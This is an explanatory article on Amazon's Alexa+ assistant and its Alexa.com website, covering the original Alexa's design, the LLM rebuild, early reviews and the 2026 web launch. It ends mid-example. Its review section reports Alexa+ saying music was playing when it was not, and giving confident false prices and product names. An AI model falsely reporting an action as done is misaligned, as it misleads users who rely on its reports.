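# Alexa.com: Amazon's Alexa+ assistant on the web

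## Alexa before generative AI, 2014 to 2024

Alexa.com is a website where people can use Alexa+, the current version of Amazon's Alexa assistant. Amazon opened it on 5 January 2026 (Digital Commerce 360, 2026), as the CES trade show began in Las Vegas. At first, only customers in Early Access, the Alexa+ trial programme, could use it.

Amazon launched Alexa in November 2014 with the Echo, an internet-connected speaker with microphones. For a decade, people used Alexa mostly by voice, to play music, set timers, check the weather and control lights. The original Alexa worked from lists of requests that programmers had anticipated. It did not use generative AI, which is software that composes new text, speech or images.

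### How the original Alexa handled a request

A request began with a wake word, by default "Alexa". Software on the speaker checked the sound in the room for that word and, after detecting it, sent the speech that followed to Amazon's servers. There, one program turned the speech into text, another classified the text, and a third carried out the request. A synthetic voice then read the reply aloud.

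Most of the difficulty lay in classifying the text. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), a paper by Amazon engineers, described the method in terms of intents and slots. An intent is an action the user may want, taken from a fixed list. A slot is a blank in that action for the user's words to fill. In programming terms, the intent corresponds to a function and the slots to its parameters. The paper's example is a horoscope add-on with one intent, GetHoroscope, and two slots, for the star sign and the date. The developer wrote sample sentences with the blanks marked, such as "what is the horoscope for {Sign}", and Amazon's software built a recogniser from them.

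Suppose a user says "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes", and the timer program has an intent called SetTimer with one slot, Duration (both names are illustrative). The speech recogniser produces the text "set a timer for ten minutes". The classifier matches this to SetTimer and puts "ten minutes" into the slot. The timer program receives a short structured message, in effect SetTimer(Duration = 10 minutes), starts the countdown and sends back a line of text, which the synthetic voice reads out. If the user had said only "set a timer", the slot would have been empty, and Alexa could have used a scripted follow-up question to get the duration. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example, in which a person asks for a cab and gets the reply "Where do you want to go?"

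A user might instead say "the pasta needs about ten minutes, give me a shout", which lacks the word "timer" and resembles none of the sample sentences. The system that Kumar and colleagues describe had two recognisers. One followed fixed rules and always accepted the sentences the developer had listed. The other was statistical and estimated the meaning of sentences outside the list, but a developer could supply only a few samples to train it. The engineers expected a model with so little data to perform poorly, so they reused data from other parts of Alexa. A loosely worded request might still succeed, but if the estimate was wrong, Alexa took the wrong action or apologised.

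Two-part requests ran into a different limit. The classifier looked for only one intent per sentence, and the message had room for only one action, but "Set a timer for ten minutes and dim the kitchen lights" contains two. Engineers could add a step to split such sentences before classifying them, but each added step meant more manual work, and people combine requests in more ways than anyone can list.

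Skills, the add-ons through which outside companies gave Alexa new functions, worked the same way. *Examining user reviews of conversational systems* (2020) describes a typical one, a guessing game called High Low. Players opened it by saying "high low game", and it had its own short list of intents. Alexa had over 25,000 skills by November 2017 and more than 90,000 by April 2019.

Skills were less easy to use. Users could ask a skill for something in a single sentence only if they had already switched it on; otherwise, they had to open it by name and then give the command. While a skill was open, users could not use the rest of Alexa, so someone in the middle of a quiz had no access to the assistant's own functions until the quiz ended. Amazon chose this separation so that a badly made skill could not spoil the assistant for everyone, but Kumar and colleagues concede that it made skills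 harder to reach and the conversation less natural. By 2017 Amazon had begun suggesting a skill when Alexa had no function of its own for a request, which helped users find skills but kept them separate.

### What a large language model does differently

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue text. It computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is given the words so far, picks one, adds it, and repeats. After "set a timer for ten", "minutes" would get a high probability and "giraffes" a very low one. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the predictions fit the training text well. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, so that it also follows instructions.

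Engineers don't have to write a list of intents for such a model. It was trained on so many ways of talking about cooking and waiting that it can handle the pasta sentence as easily as the plain command. It can also use earlier parts of a conversation, so "make it twelve" works as a follow-up. If engineers give it descriptions of the timer and the lights, it can answer the two-part request by writing two structured commands, one after the other.

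On its own, however, a language model produces only text and cannot control a device such as a lamp. It can also produce a fluent but false answer or a command with a mistake in it, and it may respond differently to the same request. The original Alexa's fixed-rule recogniser was narrow, but a sentence on its list worked every time, which is useful for tasks such as setting a kitchen timer. Amazon had to find a way to combine the two approaches when it built Alexa+.

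OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, on 30 November 2022. Anyone with a browser could now type a question in their own words, dispute the answer, and ask for a simpler one. To people used to this, rephrasing a command until a speaker understood it seemed much worse than before. Curry (2026), in *Amazon Brings Alexa+ to the Web With a ChatGPT-Style Interface*, judges that voice assistants have been secondary to text chatbots ever since, despite the hundreds of millions of Alexa speakers Amazon had sold. People also formed habits around chatbots. A GeekWire reviewer who tried Alexa.com three years after ChatGPT's release liked it for family reminders and the smart home, but had trouble imagining starting a chat there instead of in Gemini or Claude. That preference is probably common among people who took up chatbots early.

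### Many speakers, large losses

Alexa had been losing money for years when ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot did not cause its financial troubles. Amazon was already laying off Alexa staff two weeks before ChatGPT's release.

Amazon's losses on Alexa began with the price of the Echo speakers, which it generally sold at or below cost, expecting to earn the money back from customers' later spending. This is according to a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report, available in full as Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*. To judge whether the approach was working, managers used an internal estimate called downstream impact, the value of what a customer spends with Amazon after buying a device. The estimate made sense for the Kindle, Amazon's e-reader, because people who buy one then buy ebooks. It was much less reliable for the Echo. The devices team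 claimed shares of music subscriptions, shopping and Prime, Amazon's paid membership, and two teams could count the same money. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, both teams could take credit for part of the membership fee.

Amazon had sold about 50 million Alexa devices by August 2018, and in January 2019 it reported sales of more than 100 million Alexa-enabled devices. The Journal's figure for 2024 is more than 500 million worldwide. The later counts aren't directly comparable with the first, because "Alexa-enabled" includes hardware from other manufacturers. Sales still grew, but Amazon sold its speakers at or below cost, so the growth brought no profit by itself. People mostly used the Echo for things that were free. "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer," a former senior employee told the Journal.

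Amazon's devices business, which also includes Kindles, Fire TV sticks and Ring doorbells, lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021, including more than $5 billion in 2018 and more than $6 billion in 2019, according to internal documents that the Journal saw. The Journal counts the Kindle and Ring among the profitable products, so the others must have lost more than the total, but the total does not show how much of that was Alexa. Some of the money went on projects such as Astro, a household robot that cost over $1 billion to develop.

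In November 2022, Business Insider reported that Amazon's Worldwide Digital unit had lost $3 billion in the first quarter of that year, and blamed Alexa for "the vast majority" of the loss. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa on track to lose $10 billion this year* notes that the unit included Prime Video as well as Alexa and the Echo. The $10 billion in the headline is a projected loss, which Silicon UK's *Amazon Alexa Labelled ‘Colossal Failure’* attributes to the whole hardware team. Alexa was clearly very expensive, but the reporting does not establish that it lost $10 billion in a year by itself.

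Andy Jassy, who succeeded Jeff Bezos as chief executive in 2021, reviewed the profitability of each business and often asked device teams to show a path to profit without relying on downstream impact. Layoffs followed in November 2022. Carpenter (2022), in *Alexa, why is your department shrinking?*, cites a New York Times report that Amazon would cut roughly 10,000 jobs, with the devices division hit hardest. Fortune (2022) found Alexa employees among those who posted on LinkedIn that they had lost their jobs on 15 November. A year later Amazon cut "several hundred" more Alexa positions. Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa, told staff that the company was dropping some projects partly to put more into generative AI, according to AP's *Amazon lays off hundreds in its Alexa division* (2023). By July 2024 a team was preparing a new Alexa that Amazon planned to charge for, though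 some team members doubted that anyone would pay.

### The 2% figure for voice shopping

Amazon expected to make its money from Alexa through shopping rather than device sales. The evidence most often cited that this failed is that only 2% of Alexa owners had ever bought anything by voice, but that claim slightly misstates the original report.

*The Reality Behind Voice Shopping Hype* (Anand, 2018), published by the technology news site The Information on 6 August 2018, reported that about 2% of people with Alexa devices had made a purchase by voice so far that year, according to two people with knowledge of Amazon's internal figures. The figure covers about seven months and excludes people who had bought by voice only in earlier years. One of the two people said that about 90% of the buyers had not tried a second time. If each of the 50 million devices had a different owner, roughly a million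 people had bought by voice and about 100,000 of them had tried again.

Others soon repeated the finding without the time limit. Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* (2018), published the same day, gives the limit in its text but not in its headline. Amazon told Quartz that it disagreed with the numbers but offered none of its own. The company told Anand that "millions of customers" used Alexa to shop, which may be compatible with the leak, since about 20% of owners had used shopping commands more broadly, such as to hear about deals or ask where a parcel was.

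Surveys from the period gave much higher figures. Voicebot.ai, a research firm, surveyed about 1,200 American adults in June 2018 and estimated that 26.1% of smart speaker owners had bought something by voice at some point. That is a different measure from Anand's, and the sample came from one country. But about 16% in the same survey said they used their speaker to shop every month, and regular buyers should have appeared in seven months of Amazon's records. Perhaps some respondents counted checking on an order as shopping. The internal figure is better evidence if the sources reported it correctly, but they were anonymous and Amazon has never published the data.

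A second 2% figure, sometimes confused with the first, comes from a 2020 survey by eMarketer and Bizrate Insights, which Carpenter cites. In that survey, 2% of respondents said they used voice shopping tools regularly, and 63% had no interest in doing so. In 2024 an Amazon spokeswoman told the Journal that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but declined to say how much they bought or how often. Former employees on the Alexa shopping team told the newspaper that the revenue was not meaningful. In 2018, OC&C Strategy Consultants had forecast that voice shopping across all companies would reach $40 billion a year by 2022.

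Other sources of income did no better. Advertisements played through the speakers annoyed people, so Amazon limited the ads. Skills rarely earned money for the companies that made them. Jo Jaquinta, who had built more than a dozen for clients, told Anand that none he knew of had earned back its development cost, and that clients wanted skills for the publicity.

### Alexa.com before the assistant

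For most of its life, the address Alexa.com belonged to Alexa Internet, a company that tracked people's movements around the web to rank the most popular sites and had nothing to do with voice. The company started in 1996, and Amazon bought it in 1999, fifteen years before the first Echo, for $250 million in stock, as Azeez reported for the Nigerian news site TheCable. It also sold subscriptions to website owners who wanted more visitors from search engines, according to Engadget's *Amazon will shut down its Alexa.com web ranking site next year* (2021). It stopped taking new subscribers in December 2021, and Amazon's *End of Service Notice* (2022) gives 1 May 2022 as the closing date. The address then led to a page about Alexa products, according to Neowin's *Amazon brings back Alexa.com from the dead with a new purpose* (2026).

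In those years the voice assistant had a browser version at a different address, alexa.amazon.com, which was a control panel useful mainly to people with many devices. In *Removing old entities from Alexa*, a thread on the forum for the home automation software Home Assistant, one user had more than 100 devices to remove and found the phone app tedious. Another user pointed to the website, which listed every device and had a button to forget them all. A third wrote a short script that clicked through the list and deleted a chosen group.

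Then Amazon withdrew it. Tuohy's article for The Verge, *Alexa Plus’ website is live for some users*, dates this to 2022. The forum posts about the closure are undated, and it may have happened somewhat later. Visitors to the old address found a QR code for installing the mobile app. One person on the forum had to delete more than 70 devices one at a time, and another, with over 1,000 to clear, reported that the app crashed or froze after each deletion.

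## How Amazon rebuilt the assistant as Alexa+, 2025

### The promise of 2023

Amazon announced an Alexa built on generative AI in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT came out. Dave Limp, who then ran the devices business, presented it, and Amazon was confident enough to let customers register for the upgrade. Its internal target for a test version was early 2024. The launch then slipped by about a year, according to *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant* (Day and Gurman, 2025). Some early testers thought the new Alexa fell short of ChatGPT, and others found it long-winded. In internal tests, some Alexa-powered gadgets stopped working after the switch.

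Part of the trouble was the old software, which fetched replies that people had written in advance. Another part was the way Amazon organised the work. Del Rey (2024), in *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot*, reports that the company lacked enough data to train its new Alexa language model, and that separate teams, such as music and smart home, wanted to fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples) for their own purposes. Some employees said this sometimes made the assistant worse overall.

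The leaked documents date from August to early November 2024. In one, employees wrote that the wait for a reply "remains a critical issue". Testers gave the new Alexa 4.57 out of 7 for satisfaction, against a target of 5.5. Amazon had set at least three dates that year for announcing the product and missed them all. Planners expected to launch with just over 300 skills, compared with about 100,000 for the original Alexa. They calculated that 3.8 million people, nearly 10% of active Echo users, had devices too old for the new version.

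Amazon spokesperson Lauren Raemhild told Del Rey that some of these plans did not match what would eventually launch. She added that language models converse well, but getting them to carry out actions reliably is much harder. Most of the complaints reviewers made the following year support that claim.

### The announcement of 26 February 2025

Panos Panay, who had come from Microsoft in late 2023 to take over from Limp, presented Alexa+ in New York. A video showed it booking concert tickets and a restaurant table and texting a babysitter, and Panay then held what he said was a live conversation with it. Amazon (2025) described further demonstrations in a running account of the event. Users could set up a routine, a saved group of smart-home actions, by describing it aloud. If someone asked for music everywhere "but don't wake the baby", Alexa+ would play it on every speaker except those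 in the nursery. Families could forward school emails and ask questions about them. Amazon presented one demonstration, of editing a grocery list in conversation, as a future capability.

Alexa+ would cost $19.99 a month, or nothing extra for Prime members. Prime costs about $15 a month, so, as David Pogue (pogueman) points out in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, anyone who buys Alexa+ alone pays more and gets less. The price makes more sense as a way to get people to join Prime or stay in it. Including Alexa+ in Prime also meant that Amazon didn't have to find out how many members would pay for Alexa separately, and some of its staff had doubted in 2024 that they would.

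### Many models behind one voice

Amazon built Alexa+ from many AI models rather than simply replacing the old software with one large language model. Alexa vice president Daniel Rausch told The New York Times that engineers had spent several years combining more than 70 models, in an interview that Malaysia's The Star ran as *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025). Some are Amazon's own, including its Nova family of language models. Others are from outside companies, notably Anthropic's Claude. Amazon has agreed to invest about $8 billion in Anthropic. The two companies' engineers had worked together on Alexa+ for a year, according to Anthropic's *Claude and Alexa+*.

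Alexa+ uses language models through Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service that offers models from several makers. A routing system matches each request with a model, which Amazon describes as a way to balance accuracy against speed. A harder request can justify a slower, more capable model, while a simple one should get a quick answer.

The most detailed description of the system comes from a 2025 talk at re:Invent, Amazon's cloud conference, by Luu Tran, an engineer on Alexa+, and Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa AI. Kazuya published an automatic transcript of the talk in *Building and managing conversational AI at scale*. Tran said that sending every request to all the models at once and keeping the best answer would use too much computing power, so engineers combine several methods of choosing among them. Some requests, such as "Alexa, stop", need no language model, and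 a smaller, purpose-built model can find a homework deadline in a school schedule that a parent has emailed to Alexa+.

It is unclear how Alexa+ divides requests between Amazon's own models and Claude. After the launch event, an Amazon spokesperson said Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, including complex requests, according to a report carried by NBC Miami. The figure counts conversations, so Claude may still have handled a large share of the difficult ones. In an interview reposted as Kowatek's *Rebuilding Alexa*, Rausch said he could not tell which model was behind any given response.

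### Experts, and three ways to act

Alexa+ needs other software to turn a language model's text into actions. Amazon groups this software into "experts", which Amazon (2025) defines in its main announcement as "groups of systems, capabilities, APIs, and instructions" for particular types of task. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands that a program accepts from other programs. A reminder expert, for example, would contain the command that creates a reminder and the instructions for using it.

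The language model picks an expert, then one of that expert's commands, then the values for the command. This is much like the intents and slots of the original Alexa, except that the model can make several calls in a row.

Rupanagudi's example was a request to let him know if his dog, Daisy, had not been fed by noon. The request contains no command that a developer would have listed. Alexa+ has to find the camera that covers the food bowl, look for a golden retriever eating, repeat the check every day, and send a notification only if it hasn't seen the dog eat by noon.

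Many companies offer no API, or one that covers only part of what their customers want, so Amazon added software that uses a company's website as a person would. Such an agent typically loads a page, gives its contents to a model, carries out the click or typing the model selects, and repeats this on the next page. This lets Alexa+ use the services of companies that never built anything for Alexa, but it takes many steps, and a redesigned page can break it. In Amazon's example, a user has a broken oven, and Alexa+ would find a repairer through Thumbtack, a marketplace for home services, log in, arrange the visit and report back without supervision.

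Alexa+ can also hand a task to another company's agent. At the launch, Rausch demonstrated this with Suno, a service that generates songs.

These functions worked with few services at first. In July 2025, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge could use them only with Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Uber and Thumbtack, as she reports in *I tasked Alexa Plus with tackling my to-do list*.

### One request, step by step

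Suppose a user says, "Find an Italian restaurant for two on Friday at seven, book it, and text the babysitter." Amazon's launch video showed a similar request. The steps below apply Tran's description of the system to this request, and each can fail in a different way.

1. Alexa+ detects the wake word and starts loading the user's account details and time zone while the user is still talking. Other software turns the speech into text. A pause in the wrong place can cut the exchange short. Jason Del Rey of Fortune several times had to say "Alexa" again after what seemed an ordinary pause, according to Del Rey (2025), in *Is a 'pretty good' Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*.
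2. The language model chooses the experts, in this case one for restaurants and one for messages. Tran called this probably the most important and difficult step, because the system can hardly recover from a wrong choice later.
3. The model calls the restaurant search with a cuisine, a place and a time. The search can only return restaurants that the partner covers. Del Rey asked for a particular sushi restaurant that took bookings through Resy, a rival of OpenTable, and got its phone number instead of a table.
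4. The model fills in the booking, which means turning "Friday" into a date. Tuohy asked for a Friday two weeks away, and Alexa+ offered "Friday, July 31st". In 2025 that was a Thursday. She agreed, and learned of the mistake from OpenTable's confirmation message.
5. The user confirms, and Alexa+ sends the booking. If the restaurant's last table has gone in the meantime, the model has to return to the search. It must also avoid reporting a success that never happened.
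6. The model passes the time and place to the messaging expert, which needs to know who "the babysitter" is. The user never said when the babysitter should arrive, so Alexa+ has to ask or guess. A wrong date from the fourth step would go into the message too.

Tran stressed that errors compound. If each of the six steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole request would succeed only about 74% of the time. At 99% per step, that would rise to about 94%. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a system can do well in tests of single steps and still often fail to arrange a whole evening.

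Neither Tuohy nor Del Rey tried the full chain. Shorter chains did work. The Times reviewer asked for a one-day San Diego itinerary by email and received it. In July 2026, *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* (Bonggolto, 2026) relayed a Business Insider report on Moonraker, an unreleased Amazon project meant to carry out several related actions from one request "rather than stopping after one task". If that contrast with Alexa+ is accurate, customers still could not count on Alexa+ to handle the launch video's request more than a year after the video came out.

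### Making it fast

In an early internal demonstration, Alexa+ took more than 30 seconds to play a song, which Rausch called "excruciating". Chatbot users can read an answer as it appears, but someone who asks Alexa to turn on a light expects it to come on at once.

Tran's team began with standard methods, such as making independent calls at the same time and starting work before the user had finished speaking. These helped, but the models themselves remained slow. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and takes far longer to write a token than to read one. Tran put the difference at several orders of magnitude for the models Amazon was using. Engineers therefore kept the output as short as they could. They also switched off chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, even though that reasoning can make answers more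 accurate.

Amazon's engineers saved time on the input as well. Every request includes a long set of instructions that hardly changes, and the system can store the results of processing them for reuse, which is called prompt caching. Caching works only up to the first difference in the text, so the engineers put the stable instructions first and the details of each household last. They also replaced long device identifiers with short codes and restored the originals afterwards.

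Another method was to have a small, fast model predict which expert a request needed while a larger model worked on the same question. Alexa+ started acting on the prediction immediately, which saved time if the larger model chose the same expert. If it chose a different one, Alexa+ discarded the prediction and followed the larger model. Engineers could use this method only where a wrong start did no harm, so Alexa+ could look up available restaurant tables early but not book one.

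The biggest gain in speed came from calling the model less often. Engineers merged small commands into larger ones, so that the model could make one decision where it had previously made several. Making fewer decisions should also give the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

### Made-up answers and dependable lights

To limit false answers, Amazon uses grounding, in which the system looks up current information and gives it to the model along with the question. The company signed agreements with the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 other news outlets for this purpose. Grounding reduces errors but does not eliminate them, because the model's answer can still misstate the information or fail to use it.

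In a home, a model's false output can also lead to a failed action. Tran gave the example of a model that invents 67 speakers in a house with five and then "plays" music on one that doesn't exist. Engineers addressed this by giving the model the real list of devices, but Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, because fixing one problem could cause another. A list of lights helped with requests about lights but made the model worse at playing music. Examples of correct commands helped at first, but engineers kept adding more to fix individual bugs, and accuracy fell. They eventually deleted many of the examples and redesigned the commands to make their purpose obvious.

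Reliability was even harder because a language model's responses can vary so much. Tran said it was not acceptable to get lights, tickets or music right only most of the time. But as engineers made the system more consistent, it became robotic in conversation, so they allowed more variation again for requests such as "I'm bored", where variety is welcome.

Tuohy's *24 hours with Alexa Plus* shows how this could affect someone who had relied on the old system. Tuohy had a routine that started her coffee machine when she asked Alexa to make a coffee. On her first morning with Alexa+, it apologized and said it could not make coffee, but it ran the routine once she asked for it as a routine. The next morning, it said it could not run routines on demand. She had also found that she could now ask for a particular coffee directly, without a routine.

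### Early Access and the first reviews

Amazon began releasing Alexa+ to US customers in waves in March 2025, starting with owners of the Echo Show 8, 10, 15 and 21. Other people could buy one of these devices to get early access. Access was free during the trial, with or without Prime. Several advertised features were missing at the start, including food orders through the delivery service Grubhub, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon's next-gen Alexa+ assistant is here, with a few missing tricks*.

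The programme grew slowly at first. When Amazon reported that more than a million people had access, Siegler noted in *Does Emo AI Dream of Mundane Tasks?* that few of them seemed to have written about it. By July, Amazon said "many millions" of homes had access. These figures measure access rather than use. By late 2025, according to Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed*, buyers of the latest Echo devices received access automatically, and many existing users also had it.

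Reviewers tried a wide range of tasks besides the restaurant bookings above:

| Task | Reviewer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set three kitchen timers in one request | The Star | Worked |
| Cancel an alarm | The Star | No response |
| Summarise an emailed research paper | The Star | Error message: document not found |
| Turn off lights, set a thermostat and start a vacuum cleaner in one request | Tuohy | Worked |
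| Play Spotify | Del Rey | Alexa+ reported that music was playing when it was not |
| Order an Uber | Del Rey | Worked |
| Order an Uber | Consumer Reports | Home address and destination both wrong |
| Buy concert tickets | Tuohy | Reached the checkout with card details filled in; she then cancelled |
| Hire an electrician | Tuohy | Request sent, but the electrician asked her to arrange the visit herself |

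Smart-home control drew the most praise. The Consumer Reports reviewer could say "turn on the light over the sink" without knowing the light's official name, and Alexa+ switched on the fan in response to a remark that the bathroom was damp. It also understood his five-year-old son, whose pauses and repeated words the original Alexa could not handle. Creating a routine took a sentence or two instead of many taps in an app.

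The assistant was less convincing at errands, even when it completed them. Tuohy thought she could have booked her table faster in OpenTable's app, and Del Rey wondered whether four minutes of talking about football tickets was any better than searching on a phone. Tuohy did see the appeal of doing these tasks while cooking or folding laundry. She was alarmed to learn that anyone with access to her Alexa devices could order tickets, and asked Amazon for a PIN.

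Alexa+ also gave false information with confidence. It quoted Tuohy $84 for a two-day theme park ticket that cost $122. When the Times reviewer asked it to order the box grater recommended by Wirecutter, the newspaper's product-testing site, it named the wrong one, which he noticed before paying. Pogue, using an 11-inch Echo Show on loan from Amazon, found that Alexa+ worked only about half the time. TechRadar's *I've spent a week with Alexa+ early access* was more positive, but also reported "frustrating bugs".

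These were small tests at different times, on software that kept changing, so they can't establish a failure rate. They do suggest that people with many smart-home devices had more to gain from Alexa+ than people who used Alexa for basic tasks. The Times reviewer used Alexa for little more than music, timers and the weather, and he went back to the original version. The Consumer Reports reviewer, who has over 70 connected devices at home, had been moving his smart home away from Alexa but stopped because of Alexa+.

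### Amazon's replies and fixes

Amazon did not dispute most of the faults. Rausch told the Times reviewer that many would soon be fixed and that "we've got some edges to sand". The company listed the accuracy of real-time information as a known limitation. Panay told Del Rey that user feedback was "overwhelmingly positive". When Del Rey mentioned a rather snippy reply from Alexa+, Panay said Amazon was testing how much personality people wanted. For the Spotify fault, a spokesperson suggested changing a setting in the Alexa app, but Del Rey gave up after trying for ten minutes.

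Some things improved during the trial. Document uploads failed completely when the Consumer Reports reviewer first tried them, but later worked. After some weeks, Alexa+ could control a motorised curtain it had not recognised before. However, it became less reliable with his mother's apple pie recipe, which it first recalled perfectly from a photograph but two weeks later could not find without extra prompting.

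Rausch also said in an interview for *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era*, an article from the Association for Advancing Automation, that customers who moved from the original Alexa to Alexa+ listened to 25% more music. Novelty may account for some of the increase, and he did not compare them with similar customers who had not switched. Still, people would be unlikely to listen more if Alexa+ usually failed to play what they asked for.

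The partnerships took longer. Grubhub, which Amazon had named as a partner at launch, was still "coming soon" in late 2025. Amazon's main announcement, as updated in July 2026, lists Grubhub among the services Alexa+ can use, but still describes the unsupervised oven repair as something Alexa+ "will be able to" do.

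## The launch of Alexa.com, January 2026

Browser access, like ordering through Grubhub, came late. Amazon had promised it when presenting Alexa+ in February 2025, but Early Access began the next month without it. EMARKETER's *Alexa+ released minus promised features, potentially curbing customer interest*, citing The Washington Post, reports that Amazon thought several missing features weren't ready for release and that they could take more than two months to arrive. Most customers waited about nine months for the website.

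### The announcement and the page

On Monday 5 January 2026, Amazon announced that it was opening Alexa.com to everyone in Early Access. Customers only had to visit the site while logged in to their Amazon account.

Some Early Access customers had been using the site for some weeks before it opened to the whole programme on 5 January 2026. A GeekWire reviewer tried it during this quiet, partial rollout. The review probably dates from December 2025, because it came out in the same year as Alexa+ and three years after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

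The home page has a large text box in the middle. Five tabs below it (Plan, Learn, Create, Shop and Find) show sample requests when the user points at them. Icons on the left lead to recent chats, smart-home controls, the calendar and lists, and another menu leads to reminders and uploaded files. The smart-home controls and the calendar open in a panel on the right, so a user can turn down the heating without leaving the page. Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ on the web is surprisingly good*, a hands-on test from launch day, describes this layout and calls the home page uncluttered.

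Amazon released a redesigned mobile app the same day. It keeps an "Ask Alexa" box at the bottom of the screen and adds personalised suggestions and shortcuts to devices, according to GeekWire. Amazon called the design "agent-forward", which in practice means that it puts conversation ahead of menus. Volvoikar (2026) notes in *Alexa.com Is Here. Should You Actually Use It Instead of ChatGPT?* that Consumer Reports had praised the AI in Alexa+ but said the old app held it back.

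### Who could get in

Reports of the launch disagreed about whether people needed an Amazon device. Android Authority's *Amazon launches Alexa Plus website to bring the assistant to your browser* (2026) said people could now use Alexa+ "without a dedicated device". BGR's *Amazon Launches Alexa Plus For The Web* (2026) likewise presented the site as a way to reach Alexa with no Amazon product nearby. But Notebookcheck's *Amazon brings Alexa+ to the web with Alexa.com* said users needed a US Amazon account, access to Alexa+, and an Echo, Fire TV or Fire tablet linked to the account.

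Using Alexa.com required only a browser and an account already in Early Access, but joining Early Access generally required a compatible device. SlashGear's *Is Alexa+ Early Access Available To Everyone With An Alexa Device?* lists an Amazon account and a compatible device as the conditions for joining. According to TechRadar's *Alexa+ launches on the web for everyone*, Echo owners could join the waiting list by saying "Notify me when Alexa+ is available". Tom's Guide's *Amazon is giving away free Alexa+ early access* reports that buyers of a 2025 Echo skipped the list.

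An Echo owner could use Alexa.com at the office or in a hotel, but someone who had never owned an Amazon device normally couldn't sign up. Notebookcheck describes newcomers' access accurately, while the "for everyone" in TechRadar's headline overstates the access described in its own article.

By January the waiting list was no longer much of an obstacle. Panay told Fortune (2025) in early December that Alexa+ was going out that week to people on the list and anyone with an Echo. Early Access was still free, but the site worked only in the United States, for adult profiles set to US English. Amazon ended the trial terms for US customers in February 2026, when it released Alexa+ nationwide.

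"Ninety-seven percent of devices we ever shipped can support Alexa+," Daniel Rausch said at CES, in a TechCrunch interview that BusinessGhana republished. He said Amazon had sold more than 600 million devices. According to Stuff, the percentage is based on units sold rather than models, so a popular recent speaker counts for far more than an old one that sold poorly. The devices that can't run Alexa+ include the original Echo, the first Echo Dot, the first two generations of the Echo Show and the Fire 7 tablet, according to BGR's *Every Amazon Echo Speaker Compatible With Alexa+*.

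Three per cent of 600 million is 18 million devices, but this is only a rough estimate. Amazon's count of "Alexa-enabled" devices has in the past included other manufacturers' hardware, while Stuff applies the 97% to Amazon's own products. Some of the devices must also have broken or fallen out of use.

Rausch's figure looks better than the one in leaked documents from 2024, in which nearly 10% of active Echo users had devices too old for the new Alexa. Both may be correct, because the planners counted people who were using an Echo, while Rausch counted every device sold, apparently including Fire TV sticks. Amazon may also have got Alexa+ working on more of the older models by then. Rausch's figure covers how many devices can run Alexa+ and doesn't show how many owners had switched to it.

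### What people could do on the site

Amazon promised "the full power of Alexa+" in the browser. Most of its functions already existed on Echo devices or in the app, and the website mainly made them easier to see and correct.

Users can upload documents, emails and images. Alexa+ picks out the important details, adds appointments to the calendar and answers later questions, such as when the dog last had its vaccinations. People could already send files to Alexa+ in other ways, but the site lists every file and lets the user download or delete it. When Early Access began, Alexa+ could not delete files, according to EMARKETER. A Tom's Guide reviewer uploaded a school district's calendar and asked how many vacation days there were in January. Alexa+ answered two, 1 January and Martin Luther King Day, but the calendar listed both as district closures rather than vacation days.

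The calendar and reminders gain the most from a mouse and keyboard. With a few clicks, the GeekWire reviewer gave a family reminder to a different person, moved it, made it repeat every week and set Alexa to keep following up until someone had done the task. The reviewer found this much easier than making the changes by voice.

A user can ask Alexa+ for a week of breakfasts, lunches and dinners with conditions such as more protein, less sugar and lunches that a child can take to school. Alexa+ can then put the ingredients in a cart at Amazon Fresh or Whole Foods, both owned by Amazon. Some of these features were still rolling out in late January, according to Notebookcheck.

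Users can paste in a link to a recipe, ask for a version that suits their family's diet, and save it. An Echo Show can later read out the steps and set the timers. When Alexa+ supplies the recipe itself, however, it doesn't link to the site the recipe came from. The Tom's Guide reviewer got several ideas for leftover cauliflower this way and thought the lack of links was unfair to the people who wrote the recipes.

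The smart-home panel controls lights, plugs and thermostats. Amazon also advertised that users could unlock the door for a relative and check security cameras from the browser. The GeekWire reviewer could view cameras made by Ring, an Amazon company. Users can create routines on the site but can't view existing ones, add devices or remove them. The Home Assistant users who had lost Amazon's old browser control panel therefore still had no replacement.

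Amazon's January announcement did not list image generation among its examples, and BGR was unsure how well the site could generate images. Volvoikar's colleague Sean Captain found that it worked. The site's current introductory page, *Alexa+ at your fingertips*, advertises the feature.

Chats carry over between devices. A user can collect film suggestions in the browser and view them later on a Fire TV. Rausch gave an example from home in a Tom's Guide interview, *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI coming to new smart glasses* (2026). His daughter was studying for a chemistry test and asked for all the elements whose symbols don't match their names. In the browser, Alexa+ listed them and wrote a quiz, which she took on the kitchen Echo Show after dinner.

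The history page lists past conversations and the device used for each. By default it shows only the user's own, but a "Show All" switch reveals those of everyone on the account. In a family, that could include questions someone would rather keep private. Users can delete chats one at a time but can't clear them all at once from the site.

### From a school letter to a reminder

Suppose a school sends parents a PDF letter announcing a museum trip on Friday 23 January and asking them to return a consent form by Tuesday 20 January. A parent opens Alexa.com on a laptop, uploads the letter and types, "Put these dates in the family calendar, and remind me about the form the evening before it's due."

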